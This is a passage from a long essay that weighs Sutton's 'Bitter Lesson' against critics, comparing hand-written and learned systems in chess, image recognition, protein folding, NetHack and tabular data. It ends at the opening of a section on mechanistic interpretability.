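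Later work changed the recipe. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and their colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that engineers had been making their networks too large and giving them too little text. They fitted a formula with separate terms for the number of parameters *N* and the number of pieces of text *D*:

*L* = 1.69 + 406/*N*⁰·³⁴ + 411/*D*⁰·²⁸

DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion pieces of text. According to the formula, its limited size added only 0.05 to its loss, while its limited text added 0.25. With roughly the same computation, the researchers trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. The formula predicts a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher, and Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. Epoch later found errors in the fitted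 numbers, but its corrected version still supports increasing parameters and text at about the same rate.

The constant 1.69 stands for uncertainty that no model can remove, because a sentence can usually continue in more than one way. The loss can therefore never reach zero, and the 2020 formula can only approximate it over the range that Kaplan and colleagues measured. The two-term formula also shows that more computation is not enough without more training text.

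A lower loss also does not always mean a new ability. The loss is an average over everything in the text, including spelling, names and stock phrases, so a model can improve on it without getting better at arithmetic. Abilities can also improve unevenly while the loss falls steadily. Suppose a sum takes ten steps and one mistake ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time finishes correctly in 11 per cent of attempts. With 90 per cent accuracy per step it succeeds in 35 per cent of attempts, and with 99 per cent accuracy it succeeds in 90 per cent.

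In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in larger models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a ten-step sum with one wrong step. Their explanation makes the jumps less mysterious, but someone who needs the right total will still see a sudden improvement. Reinforcement learning can also make a language model much better at mathematics without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

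The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks which problems are similar enough to search and learning for the lesson to apply, and what people should do about the rest. Much probably depends on how hard it is to find out whether an attempt worked. A chess program can get the result of a game within seconds, and software can check a formal proof. A city that changes its school system may wait fifteen years for a result that also depends on whatever else happened in that time.

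### When a head start becomes a limit

Sutton gives several reasons why built-in knowledge should do harm in the long run. It takes researchers' time away from general methods, and they become attached to the approach they have invested in. It also tends to complicate programs in ways that make them less able to use more computation.

Simple arithmetic can illustrate a further reason. Take two systems that learn from *n* thousand examples, one with a built-in assumption and one without, and suppose that their error rates are

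with the assumption: 4% + 20%/*n*

without it: 100%/*n*

With 5,000 examples, the first system makes 8 per cent errors and the second 20 per cent. At 20,000 examples, both make 5 per cent. At 100,000, the first still makes 4.2 per cent, while the second makes 1 per cent. The constant 4 per cent comes from cases in which the assumption is false, and more data does not remove it. If the assumption were always true, the constant would vanish and the first system would always stay ahead, although its lead would eventually become negligible. The fourth step of Sutton's argument is therefore much stronger against knowledge that is only roughly right, as most hand-written rules about butterflies are, than against knowledge that is exactly right.

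Brooks's main example, convolution, is close to the harmless case. A convolutional network repeats one small detector across the whole picture, and Brooks estimates that having to learn this design would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. Sutton mentions convolution and evidently doesn't object to it. Vision networks with less of this structure later caught up, but only with very large collections of pictures. A reader who commented on Brooks's essay described the aim well as building in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones, but added that nobody has an obvious way to do this.

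Brooks also thinks that the human work has shifted to choosing an architecture for each problem and collecting and labelling the examples. One vision network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person would make this mistake, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white, but the network had no built-in way to work out an object's real colour under changing light. Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to answer that more labelled pictures would fix this, because the people who label them are also putting in knowledge. Bailey (2019), in *The Wrong Classroom*, summarises Brooks as denying that any of the famous successes was ever pure search and learning.

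Sutton can accept most of what Brooks says about architecture, because he wants methods that discover things, and people have to design those methods. Brooks's point about data is harder for him to accept. Labelling still takes less effort than writing rules, since a person can label a butterfly without knowing how she recognised it, and later researchers can train quite different networks on the same labels. Language models reduced that effort further by learning from text that people had written for other purposes.

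But AI companies have since returned to something closer to what Brooks described. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, reports that a supply chain of firms builds practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. Each environment takes human work and covers a limited set of skills. He thinks this is hard to reconcile with the belief that machines that learn as people do will soon exist, because such machines wouldn't need these environments.

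### Physics envy

Sutton and Yudkowsky would both have rejected the hand-written butterfly. Sutton wants machines to discover things as people do, and thinks that building in what people have discovered makes it harder to see how discovery works. Yudkowsky likewise wanted an AI to create its own concepts so that it could use and improve them. They disagree about how much the designer has to supply before a machine can do this.

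Yudkowsky described most of AI's first fifty years as "physics envy", the search for one simple principle that would explain intelligence the way a few equations explain the motion of the planets. Physicists win Nobel Prizes for discovering a hidden layer beneath familiar things, but AI researchers already know that the bottom layer of their machines is ones and zeros. They have to work out how to arrange these into something interesting, just as someone who knows that bicycles consist of atoms must still work out where to put the atoms to build one.

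Yudkowsky thought that researchers wasted good ideas by treating each new method as a theory of intelligence and discarding it when it turned out not to be the whole truth. Lenat's Eurisko could modify its own rules of thumb, which might have been useful inside many other programs, but hardly anyone reused the technique. The tools that survived, such as search trees and neural networks, were those that worked on their own. Yudkowsky called these methods "generically intelligent" because they could learn any problem on which their performance could be improved gradually enough for the computing power available. He didn't think this made them generally intelligent, since that would take many specialised parts designed to work together. He advised designers to assume that the problem was always deeper than it looked.

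Sutton draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In the Patel interview, he recalled that researchers used to call search and learning "weak methods" because they lacked the power of human knowledge, and said that the weak methods had "totally won". He agrees with Yudkowsky that the contents of minds are enormously complex, but he sees this as a reason to have systems learn them, since the complexity comes from the world and is endless.

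Events since 2002 have favoured Sutton. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, is a stack of 96 layers with almost the same design, and a programmer can define such a network in a few hundred lines of code. Nobody designed separate parts of it to form concepts or to deliberate. By Yudkowsky's standards this was a clear case of physics envy, yet it worked far better than he had led readers to expect. His description of generic methods allowed for this success, because it made the range of problems they could learn depend on computing power, but he underestimated how much of language and reasoning would fall within that range.

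Yudkowsky was right that not every simple design would work. Kaplan and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, with an older network, the LSTM. The two did equally well on the first words of a passage, but the LSTM fell behind on later words, where it had more text to keep track of. Sutton's own plan for an intelligent agent also has several designed parts. One chooses actions, another predicts how well things will turn out, a third represents the current situation, and a fourth predicts the consequences of actions. The agent has to learn the contents of all four parts, but a person chose which parts to include. This plan has far less architecture than Yudkowsky had in mind, but it relies on more than one principle.

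### How much to build in

Defenders of built-in structure often start with the no-free-lunch theorem, which the computer scientist David Wolpert published in the 1990s. Suppose a system must label each picture in a collection as a butterfly or not, and has seen the correct labels for all but three. There are eight possible ways to label those three. Averaged over all eight, any method of guessing gets 1.5 of the three pictures right, which is no better than tossing a coin. A system can beat chance only if some labelings are more likely than others and it is biased towards those.

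But the theorem doesn't establish how specific that bias has to be, and the real world is nothing like an average over all possible worlds. In 2023 Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued that much of the data people care about has simple structure, and showed that neural networks are biased toward simple solutions even before training. A bias toward simplicity is a much broader assumption than built-in concepts of objects or other minds, and Sutton has no reason to object to it.

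Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman and their colleagues argued in a 2017 paper for building more into machines. They wanted machines to start, as they think infants do, with a basic understanding of physical objects and of other people's goals. They also wanted machines to form causal explanations and combine old concepts into new ones. Their evidence was mostly about speed of learning. A well-known network had trained for about 924 hours on each of a set of Atari video games, while the human player it was compared with had practised for two hours. In Frostbite, which requires a player to build an igloo from ice floes, the network still scored less than a tenth of what the human did.

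Machines have since come to learn much faster without anyone writing a game's physics into them. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero, which learns to predict what will happen in a game and uses search to plan ahead, reached a median of 109 per cent of the human score across 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each. Lake and colleagues were right that a model of the world makes learning faster, but the case for having people supply the model's contents looks weaker than it did in 2017.

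Gary Marcus made a related argument in 2018 about AlphaZero, whose makers had stressed how little they told it. He observed that people had given it a sophisticated method for searching through moves, which it did not learn from data. He proposed that machines should also start with ways of representing things such as objects, places and causes. The observation is correct, but search is one of Sutton's two favourite methods, so it is an odd example to use against him. Sutton thinks people should stop trying to write lists of built-in representations like the one Marcus proposed.

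François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected in 2019 to judging the intelligence of either hand-written or learned systems by their skill at a task, since a developer can produce that skill by writing rules or supplying unlimited training data. He defined intelligence as efficiency in turning prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. He designed a set of puzzles with coloured grids, called ARC, that assume only basic knowledge such as counting, simple geometry and the fact that objects persist. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model solved 76 per cent of a hidden set on a limited budget, and 88 per cent with 172 times as much computation. It had trained on the public puzzles and a huge amount of human text. The result is a success for learning and search, but under Chollet's definition so much training counts against it.

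### Hanson and Yudkowsky on content

In late 2008, Yudkowsky debated a different kind of built-in knowledge with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, as part of an argument over whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson thought that a capable mind gets most of its power from content, a huge stock of facts and small insights, and that people overrated architecture. He therefore admired Cyc and, like Lenat, thought that writing knowledge by hand was a sensible way to start an AI system. Because content takes a long time to accumulate and many firms could trade it, he expected gradual progress across the whole economy.

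Yudkowsky replied that fairly few changes to the brain separate humans from chimpanzees, so a better architecture might collect its own content quickly. Hanson thought the difference came largely from the human ability to share what others had learned, which let content build up over generations.

The argument resumed in 2017, when AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level at Go within days, without studying any human games. Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side. Hanson answered that Go is a narrow task and that success at it is weak evidence about broad abilities.

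Language models don't fully fit either position. They depend on an enormous amount of human content, as Hanson would have expected, but they learned nearly all of it, and Cyc's handwritten assertions played almost no part. Their architecture is general and takes in content quickly, as Yudkowsky hoped, but it is much simpler than the one he described in 2002. Neither man predicted that a simple network would absorb the content of a large library in a few months.

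### Sutton on language models

Sutton is less sure that language models follow *The Bitter Lesson* than the many people who cite it as a reason to build larger ones. He told Patel that the models clearly use massive computation and that their success with language had surprised him. But he also sees them as a way of putting in human knowledge, since they improve as people add more of it. He expects them to reach the limits of the available text and then be surpassed by systems that learn from their own experience, which would make language models another example of the bitter lesson.

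Part of Sutton's objection is that a model that learns from text finds out what a person wrote next, but not what would have happened if it had acted differently. He thinks that without a goal there is no right thing to say, so the model has nothing to check its knowledge against. A squirrel that jumps for a branch, by contrast, finds out at once whether it was right. Patel suggested that models could start with text and learn from experience later. Sutton answered that researchers could always have started from human knowledge, but that in practice this had always turned out badly because they got locked into that approach.

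Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, disagrees about the starting point. He borrows a comparison between human text and fossil fuels, which will run out but got people from water wheels to solar panels. AlphaGo started from human games and was still superhuman, although AlphaZero later did better without them. Patel adds that models have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad through reinforcement learning, which could not have worked from scratch. This is because a network that solves a problem once in a billion attempts almost never receives a reward to learn from. If imitating human mathematicians raises its success rate to one in ten, a thousand attempts yield about a hundred rewards.

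This is a good answer to the claim that human knowledge always does harm, but it leaves open whether systems that start from text will eventually lose to systems that don't. Patel thinks they probably will. He also agrees with several of Sutton's complaints. Most of a language model's computation goes to answering users, and the model learns nothing from it. In reinforcement learning, the model learns very little from each attempt, because it may produce tens of thousands of tokens before getting a single verdict of right or wrong. Turing had warned of a similar problem with teaching by reward and punishment. A harsher reply, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, calls Sutton's description of language models "deeply confused" and accuses him of ruling out abilities by definition, even when people can point to models that have them.

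Sutton came close to Brooks's view when he said in the interview that nothing in gradient descent makes a network generalize well to new situations. He thinks some networks do so because researchers kept adjusting them until they found a version that did. If he is right, the success of learned systems owes a good deal to human ingenuity. Sutton regards this as a defect that better algorithms should remove, whereas Brooks expects people to keep supplying the ingenuity.

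Sutton also rejects the popular reading of his essay as advice to buy more chips. According to IBM's *O homem que ensinou a IA a aprender*, he considers more computation helpful but not central to intelligence. The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture* reports that he said in June 2026 that generative AI can't make real discoveries, because it imitates its training data and can't evaluate its own output. This claim seems too strong for mathematics and programming, where software can check answers and training can reward correct ones. It is more plausible for questions that only an experiment can settle.

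In July 2026 Sutton left Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, quotes his view that current deep learning is "weak and inefficient" and needs new ideas rather than more tweaks. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, the two argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations for as long as it runs. They call training on artificial data "a big mistake", and Sutton estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence.

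Oak Lab aims to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts. Brooks gave the same figure for the brain in 2019, when he argued that researchers should count everything a solution requires. Oak Lab would need an enormous gain in efficiency to reach its goal. Most of that gain would have to come from better algorithms and chips, which people would probably have to design.

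## Hand-written and learned systems compared on the same task

Sutton's argument from computation covers seventy years and many kinds of program, so his examples often differ in more than the one respect he cares about. It helps to compare systems built for the same task and ask which parts of each were written by hand, which were learned, and what else differed. Clean comparisons are rare because the winner has often had more computation or data as well, and nearly every system mixes hand-written and learned parts.

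### Chess

A chess program has two main parts. The search looks ahead through possible moves, and the evaluation gives each position it reaches a number that estimates which side stands better. In Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the evaluation was essentially a weighted sum:

*E* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

Each *f* measured a feature of the position, such as king safety or a rook on an open file, and each *w* set how much that feature counted. Engineers chose the roughly 8,000 features with advice from grandmasters and set most of the weights by hand. Learning contributed little beyond automatic tuning of a few weights and the use of statistics from 700,000 master games to help choose opening moves. The search ran on 480 purpose-built chips and examined up to about 200 million positions a second.

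Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½ to 2½, a year after losing to him 4 to 2. Between the matches, IBM more than doubled the number of chips and added to the roughly 6,400 features. Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from faster search and how much from added chess knowledge, and six games against one opponent are a small sample.

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned its evaluation instead. It started with random parameters and played 44 million games against itself, from which it learned both to judge positions and to guess which moves were worth examining. People supplied the rules of chess, the design of the network and the search method. In a match that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish 8, a leading open-source program with a hand-written evaluation. It won 155, lost 6 and drew 839, which gave it 57.45 per cent of the points. In the Elo system, the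 usual rating scale for chess, that share corresponds to a lead of

400 × log₁₀(0.5745 / 0.4255) ≈ 52 points

This is a clear but modest lead. The two programs differed more strikingly in search speed, with AlphaZero examining about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million.

Each of AlphaZero's evaluations took far more arithmetic, though, and it played on four chips designed for neural networks while Stockfish used ordinary processors. DeepMind trained AlphaZero on about 5,000 such chips for nine hours. Volunteers had worked on Stockfish for years, testing their changes in thousands of games on donated computers. There is no obvious way to weigh these resources against each other. The programs also used different search methods, so the match didn't isolate the effect of learning the evaluation.

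Stockfish's own developers came much closer to isolating it. In 2020 they added a small network for evaluation and kept their hand-written search. Yu Nasu had invented the network's design for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. For each side it had 40,960 yes-or-no inputs, one for every combination of the king's square with the type and square of another piece. Most moves change only a few of these inputs, so the program can update the first layer with a few additions and subtractions instead of recalculating it. This kept evaluation fast enough to search millions of positions a second on an ordinary processor. According to the release notes, the new version typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games against its predecessor as it lost. It contained other improvements, but the network accounted for most of the gain.

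The first of these networks learned from positions that Stockfish had scored by searching several moves ahead with its old, hand-written evaluation. The network learned to predict those scores without searching, so much of the programmers' chess knowledge survived in the training data. In 2023 the developers deleted the old evaluation, which made up about a quarter of the program's code, and estimated the loss in strength at around 2 Elo points.

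The strongest engines now combine a learned evaluation with a search that people wrote. Stockfish still uses many hand-written rules to cut short unpromising lines, and a program helps tune their numerical settings. Its main rival, Leela Chess Zero, follows AlphaZero's design and runs a much larger network on graphics processors. In 2024, DeepMind researchers trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to play without searching, using about 15 billion values that Stockfish had assigned to moves. It reached a rating of 2,895 against people in fast online games, which is grandmaster strength, but it remained weaker than Stockfish.

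### Pictures, from hand-designed features to transformers

The 2012 ImageNet contest gave every team the same 1.2 million labelled pictures in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each new picture, and it made an error only if all five were wrong.

The best conventional entries described each picture with features that people had designed. One widely used feature, called SIFT, divides a small patch into 16 cells and records how strongly the brightness in each cell changes in eight directions, which gives 128 numbers. A learned classifier then related these numbers to the categories, so even these entries were partly learned. The network now known as AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, learned the features as well. Its makers built in convolution, the repeated small detector that Brooks defends, and enlarged the training set with shifted and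 mirrored copies of the pictures.

AlexNet's error was 15.3 per cent, and the next team's was 26.2 per cent. The 2011 winner's error had been about 26 per cent, so designing better features by hand was no longer producing much progress. The winning entry used extra ImageNet pictures in training, but without them the error was still only 16.4 per cent. The rules set no limit on computation. One AlexNet network took five to six days to train on two graphics cards made for video games, and nobody tested how well the other methods would have done with a similar amount of computation.

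The size of the training collection mattered a great deal. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus tried a similar network on Caltech-101, an older test with about a hundred categories. When they trained it from scratch on 30 pictures per category, or about 3,000 in all, it got 46.5 per cent right, compared with 84.3 per cent for an earlier method that used hand-designed features. A network that had already trained on ImageNet got 86.5 per cent after they retrained only its last layer on Caltech-101.

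In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google ran a similar test of convolution. They cut each picture into squares and gave them to a transformer, the general design that language models use. The transformer had to learn that neighbouring squares belong together and that a butterfly looks the same wherever it appears, because neither was built into its design. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for one large convolutional network and one large transformer, after initial training on image collections of three sizes.

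| Pictures in the initial training | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 81.3% | 76.5% |
| 14 million | 85.4% | 85.2% |
| 300 million | 87.5% | 87.8% |

The figures come from two papers that differ in details such as image resolution, so the small gaps in the lower rows mean little. But on the largest collection, the transformer needed about a fifteenth of the computation.

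Two later experiments complicate this result. Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Facebook took a smaller transformer that had scored 77.9 per cent after training on the 1.3 million pictures and raised its score to 83.1 per cent without adding new pictures, mainly by cropping, distorting and blending the ones they had. This method also builds in an assumption, but through the data rather than the architecture. For example, adding a mirrored butterfly to the training set trains the network to treat mirroring as irrelevant to the category. In 2023 DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about four billion pictures and matched the published results of vision transformers that had used similar amounts of computation, so convolution's built-in assumption had not held it back, at least at that scale.

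Transformers are nevertheless the usual choice for large general-purpose vision systems. Meta's DINOv3, from 2025, has seven billion parameters and was trained on 1.7 billion unlabeled images. Meta also released small convolutional networks, trained to imitate it, for devices with little computing power. Hand-designed features remain common in one area, matching points between photographs to reconstruct a scene in three dimensions, where the program can check the matches against exact geometry.

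### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. When DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, the public database held about 170,000 known structures, very few compared with the number of pictures used to train image recognition systems. DeepMind partly made up for the shortage by designing the network around what people knew about proteins.

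Its input included matching sequences from other species, because two positions that change together over evolution are often in contact. The network also kept a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, and updated the entry for A and C by combining those for A and B and for B and C. This suits distances, which must satisfy

*d*(A, C) ≤ *d*(A, B) + *d*(B, C)

The design made the rule easy to learn but didn't enforce it. The last part of the network treated each amino acid as a rigid body with a position and an orientation, and rotating the whole protein didn't change the result of its calculations. Afterward, a hand-written physical model could remove any remaining collisions between atoms.

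In the 2020 round of CASP, a contest to predict protein structures that the entrants haven't seen, AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, while the next-best group's was 2.8. Most of the strong rivals also used trained networks, so the contest compared ways of designing a learning system, and the teams had very different budgets. DeepMind also tested versions of AlphaFold 2 with parts removed or replaced. Replacing the calculation whose result doesn't depend on the protein's orientation made little difference alone. It reduced accuracy much more when the researchers also stopped the network from feeding its output back in for another round.

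AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind published in 2024, dropped the rigid bodies and everything that made the calculation independent of orientation. It uses a method called diffusion, which starts with atoms in random positions and moves them step by step to where they probably belong. To teach it that orientation doesn't matter, the researchers trained it on 48 randomly rotated and shifted copies of each structure at a time. They also reduced the processing of related sequences but kept the updates based on triangles.

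AlphaFold 3's developers removed the geometry for a practical reason. It suited proteins, but it had become an obstacle because AlphaFold 3 was also supposed to handle DNA, drugs and other molecules, which aren't made of amino acids.

Accuracy rose slightly for single proteins and more for pairs, where the share of acceptable predictions went from about 68 to about 77 per cent. On a standard test with drug-like molecules, AlphaFold 3 placed about 76 per cent of them correctly, compared with about 52 per cent for a conventional docking program, even though the docking program started from the protein's real structure. But the new network sometimes produced overlapping atoms, and in about 4 per cent of cases on that test it made a mirror-image error in the molecule. It also tended to predict a definite shape for floppy stretches of protein that have none. The researchers reduced this last problem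 by adding AlphaFold 2's predictions to the training data, so the newer system learned partly from the older one's output, as had happened with Stockfish.

AlphaFold 3 also had newer data, more kinds of molecule to learn from and a different way of producing structures, so nobody can attribute its gain over AlphaFold 2 to removing geometry. The comparison does show that a system can reach higher accuracy without that geometry. Apple researchers went further in 2025 with SimpleFold, which also omits the triangles and the related sequences. It has three billion parameters and learned from about nine million structures, nearly all of them predictions by other programs. Its accuracy on standard tests came close to AlphaFold 2's but didn't exceed it.

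### NetHack, where the rules won

NetHack is a computer game from 1987 in which the player explores a dungeon drawn in text symbols. Every game has a new dungeon, and death is final. To win, the player must fetch an amulet from around 50 levels down and escape with it, which can take hundreds of thousands of steps. A 2021 competition to write or train a program that could do this had 483 registered entrants.

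*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that rule-based programs took the first three places in the competition. The winner's median score was nearly three times that of the best entry in the category for neural networks. Even that entry, by the team RAPH, was largely hand-written. Rules decided when the game character should eat, explore or fight, and only the fighting used a trained network.

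The winning program, AutoAscend, consisted of strategies that could interrupt one another. It stopped exploring when it detected a monster and stopped fighting when the character needed emergency healing. In a fight, it scored each of 34 possible actions and chose the one with the highest score. Its rules made a hungry character eat fresh, safe corpses first, then stored rations, and pray only if it was fainting and had not prayed in the last 500 turns.

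People who knew the game or could read its fan-made wiki could easily come up with rules like these, but a network that learned by trial and error had no good way to use the wiki. Hambro and colleagues add that rewards in NetHack are too rare for such a network to discover long plans easily. But the competition did not test large-scale learning. Most of the neural entries were based on two example programs from the organisers' starter kit and another team. One of these programs reached an average score of about 700 after less than a day on a single graphics card. The rule-based teams wrote many thousands of lines of code, and nobody measured how many hours either group worked.

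The rule-based programs beat the learned ones, but no program came close to winning the game. AutoAscend's median score was 5,300, not far above what NetHack players consider a beginner's score, while people who win the game average about 7 million.

Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, tried to close the gap by training networks on games played by AutoAscend. They changed its code to record which strategy it was following at each moment. Their best network improved on earlier purely neural ones by 127 per cent when it learned only from recorded games, and by 25 per cent when it could also play. It still trailed the best rule-based programs, and they found that scaling up alone would not close the gap. They put the original gap at more than fourfold, perhaps because they did not count RAPH's hybrid as a neural entry.

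Most language models play NetHack badly through single keypresses, even though their training text includes a good deal of advice about the game, which should give them an advantage. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, the strongest of which was GPT-5, and the average model barely got beyond the first level of the dungeon. They then gave the models 78 hand-written skills, such as exploring a level or fighting a monster at close range. The average depth rose from 1.2 to 2.9 levels, and the cost of a game fell from $4.35 to $0.59, because one decision could now set off many keypresses.

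The advantage also grew when Cupiał and colleagues trained two small models by reinforcement learning. Over the same number of updates, the versions that used skills gained about seven times as much depth as the versions that used keypresses. However, a skill covers several steps of the game, so the models that used skills may have seen more of the game in the same number of decisions.

The skills had the kind of gaps Yudkowsky predicted for special-purpose code. In one game a guard found the character in a vault and demanded that it drop its gold, but nobody had written a skill for that. GPT-5 tried several skills without success. The researchers had also let it press keys directly, so it dropped the gold that way, walked out and went back to using skills.

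The newest agents get much further. A common measure of progress, described by Epoch AI, combines the deepest dungeon level with the character's highest experience level. It runs from 0 to 100 and is meant to reflect how often people who got that far went on to win. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of five published games by GPT-6 Astra reached 20.6 per cent. Its own agent, which used GPT-5.6 and could search a log of everything that had happened, reached 25.7 per cent in its best first game. When the agent could play the same dungeon five times and keep its log, its best result was 40.8 per cent, though knowing the dungeon presumably helped. These scores are not typical, and the best game in each set of five averaged 24.5 per cent.

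In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) let six models revise their own notes and tools between rounds of ten games, without changing the models' parameters. Claude Opus 5.5's average game score rose from about 2,000 points to about 6,000 over 40 rounds, and none of the other five models improved reliably.

Claude's and AutoAscend's scores can't settle whether language models have overtaken a rule-based program from 2021, because the two played under different conditions. Claude always played a Valkyrie, one of the easiest characters, and had an expert guide to the game. AutoAscend's 5,300 is a median over every kind of character, including weak ones such as the Tourist, and one in twenty of its Valkyries scored more than 30,000.

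### Tables, graphs and time series

Specialised designs also remain in use for data with a definite structure. Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, reviewed 186 papers on nine kinds of data, including tables, graphs, time series and molecules, to assess whether language models can replace the models people designed for each kind. Most of those specialised models are trained, so the review is evidence about assumptions built into a learning system rather than about hand-written rules.

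A graph here is a set of items with links between them, such as people and their friendships. The order in which the people are listed doesn't change the friendships, and a graph neural network is designed to ignore that order, but a language model reads the list in order. In one study from the review, describing the same graph in different words changed a model's accuracy by 5 to 62 percentage points, depending on the task.

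Forecasting is the best-controlled case. Researchers took three systems that used a language model to predict time series, such as electricity demand, and removed or replaced the language model. On thirteen datasets, the reduced systems did as well as the originals or better in most comparisons, and took up to a thousand times less computing time to train and run. Shuffling the input barely affected the original systems' predictions, which suggests that they made little use of the order of events.

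Language models make better predictions from tables than gradient-boosted trees when there are only a few labelled examples, but fall behind as more become available. Gradient-boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before. In vision, by contrast, the more general design needed more data. Language models need few labelled examples because their earlier training supplies the assumptions that a specialised design gets from its designer. For example, a model given a table of patients has already learned from text that age and blood pressure matter for heart disease. A comparison of how much data each system needs therefore has to include the data it learned from before the task.

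TabPFN, a network trained without any text, is another example. It was trained on a huge number of artificial tables and then beat boosted trees on small real ones. Its architecture contains few assumptions about tables. It learned most of its assumptions from the artificial tables, which a hand-written program generated.

Rezaee found no case in which a language model had clearly taken over the structural part of a specialised model's work. In a partial exception from chemistry, a network trained on 1.1 billion molecules written as character strings beat graph-based networks on several tasks, though smaller models of the same type had trouble with rings and branches. The comparisons in the review are often weak. Of the twelve it relies on most, only four reported or controlled the amount of computation, and in four, one side had information that the other lacked. One person selected the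 papers, and many of the language models in them are several generations old.

Rezaee concludes that specialisation has moved to other parts of the system rather than disappeared. For example, some protein models that took only sequences as input later regained a separate source of information about shape. The conclusion fits many of the cases but is hard to refute, because almost any useful component can count as specialisation that has moved.

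### Data, stability and the cost of error

Built-in structure helps most when data is scarce. Data is plentiful in chess, because a program can generate as many games as its computation allows and the rules determine who won each one. Learned evaluation replaced hand-written evaluation most completely there. In vision, systems with less built-in structure became more competitive as image collections grew, although better training methods later changed how much data they needed. Biologists couldn't easily enlarge their collection of protein structures, and systems with less built-in geometry did well partly by learning from the predictions of a system that had more.

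AlphaFold 2's built-in assumption that a protein's orientation doesn't matter was harmless, because rotating a protein never changes its shape. AlphaFold 3 could learn this from rotated copies, but this required extra computation. Hand-written rules for judging chess positions, however, are only roughly right, so a better evaluation had to depart from them.

There is less evidence on how the stability of a task affects each approach. Volunteers could improve Stockfish's evaluation for over a decade because the rules of chess stayed the same. Hambro and colleagues report that several older NetHack programs had got ahead by exploiting bugs, and lost that advantage once the game's developers fixed the bugs. Change can hurt trained systems too. Rezaee reports that general-purpose networks for tables are strongest when new data resembles the old, and that boosted trees and other specialised methods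 match or beat them when the data drifts over time. Structure tied to the details of one version of a task, like the rigid amino acids in AlphaFold, seems to become outdated fastest, whether a person or a training process put it there.

When mistakes have serious consequences, hand-written code is valuable mainly if people can state exactly what a mistake is. Chess engines test their learned evaluations by searching through legal moves, because an evaluation is only an estimate and one bad move can lose the game. Chemists can also define a mirror-image error precisely, and a few lines of code can detect one. DeepMind's researchers therefore had AlphaFold 3 produce several structures for each molecule and used a hand-written penalty to rank those with such errors lower, instead of putting the old geometry back into the model.

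## What trained networks build inside themselves

AlphaFold 3 learned from rotated copies of protein structures that rotation doesn't change a protein's shape. Its parameters could store that fact as a compact rule or as many separate cases, and the model's accuracy doesn't show which. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to answer such questions by analyzing the internal components of trained networks. They look for circuits, sets of components that together carry out one identifiable computation.

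### When a part has a function

A learned functional structure does something identifiable, and it is in the network because it helped during training. To show that a structure meets this description, researchers have to work out what it computes, check that the network performs worse without it, and explain how training produced it.

Damaging a network and seeing what fails can mislead researchers about what the damaged part does. Setting one super weight to zero ruins Llama-7B, but this doesn't show that the weight itself produces each ability the model loses. Cutting a car's fuel pipe also stops it from turning corners, though the pipe doesn't steer. An ability can also survive the loss of the structure that normally produces it. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues removed the parts of GPT-2 small, an early language model, that copy a person's name into the next word, and other parts took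 over some of the copying.

A network can also contain information as a by-product, without ever using it, just as bone is white without benefiting from the colour. A researcher who finds this information may mistake it for part of how the network works.

Whether a biological trait is an adaptation also depends on its history, but biologists mostly have to infer that history from how well the trait's parts fit a problem. Researchers who study networks can save a copy of the network at every stage of training, and they can repeat the training with one ingredient left out. This has worked best on very small networks.

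### Addition on a clock face

Modular addition is addition on a clock, where seven hours after eight o'clock is three o'clock, so 8 + 7 = 3. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to add on a clock with 113 numbers. They trained the networks on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113²) possible sums and tested them on the rest. Each number entered the network as an arbitrary label, with no indication that 7 comes just before 8.

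The researchers found that the network turned each number into an angle and added the angles. It represented an angle *x* by its cosine and sine, and combined two of them by rules from school trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

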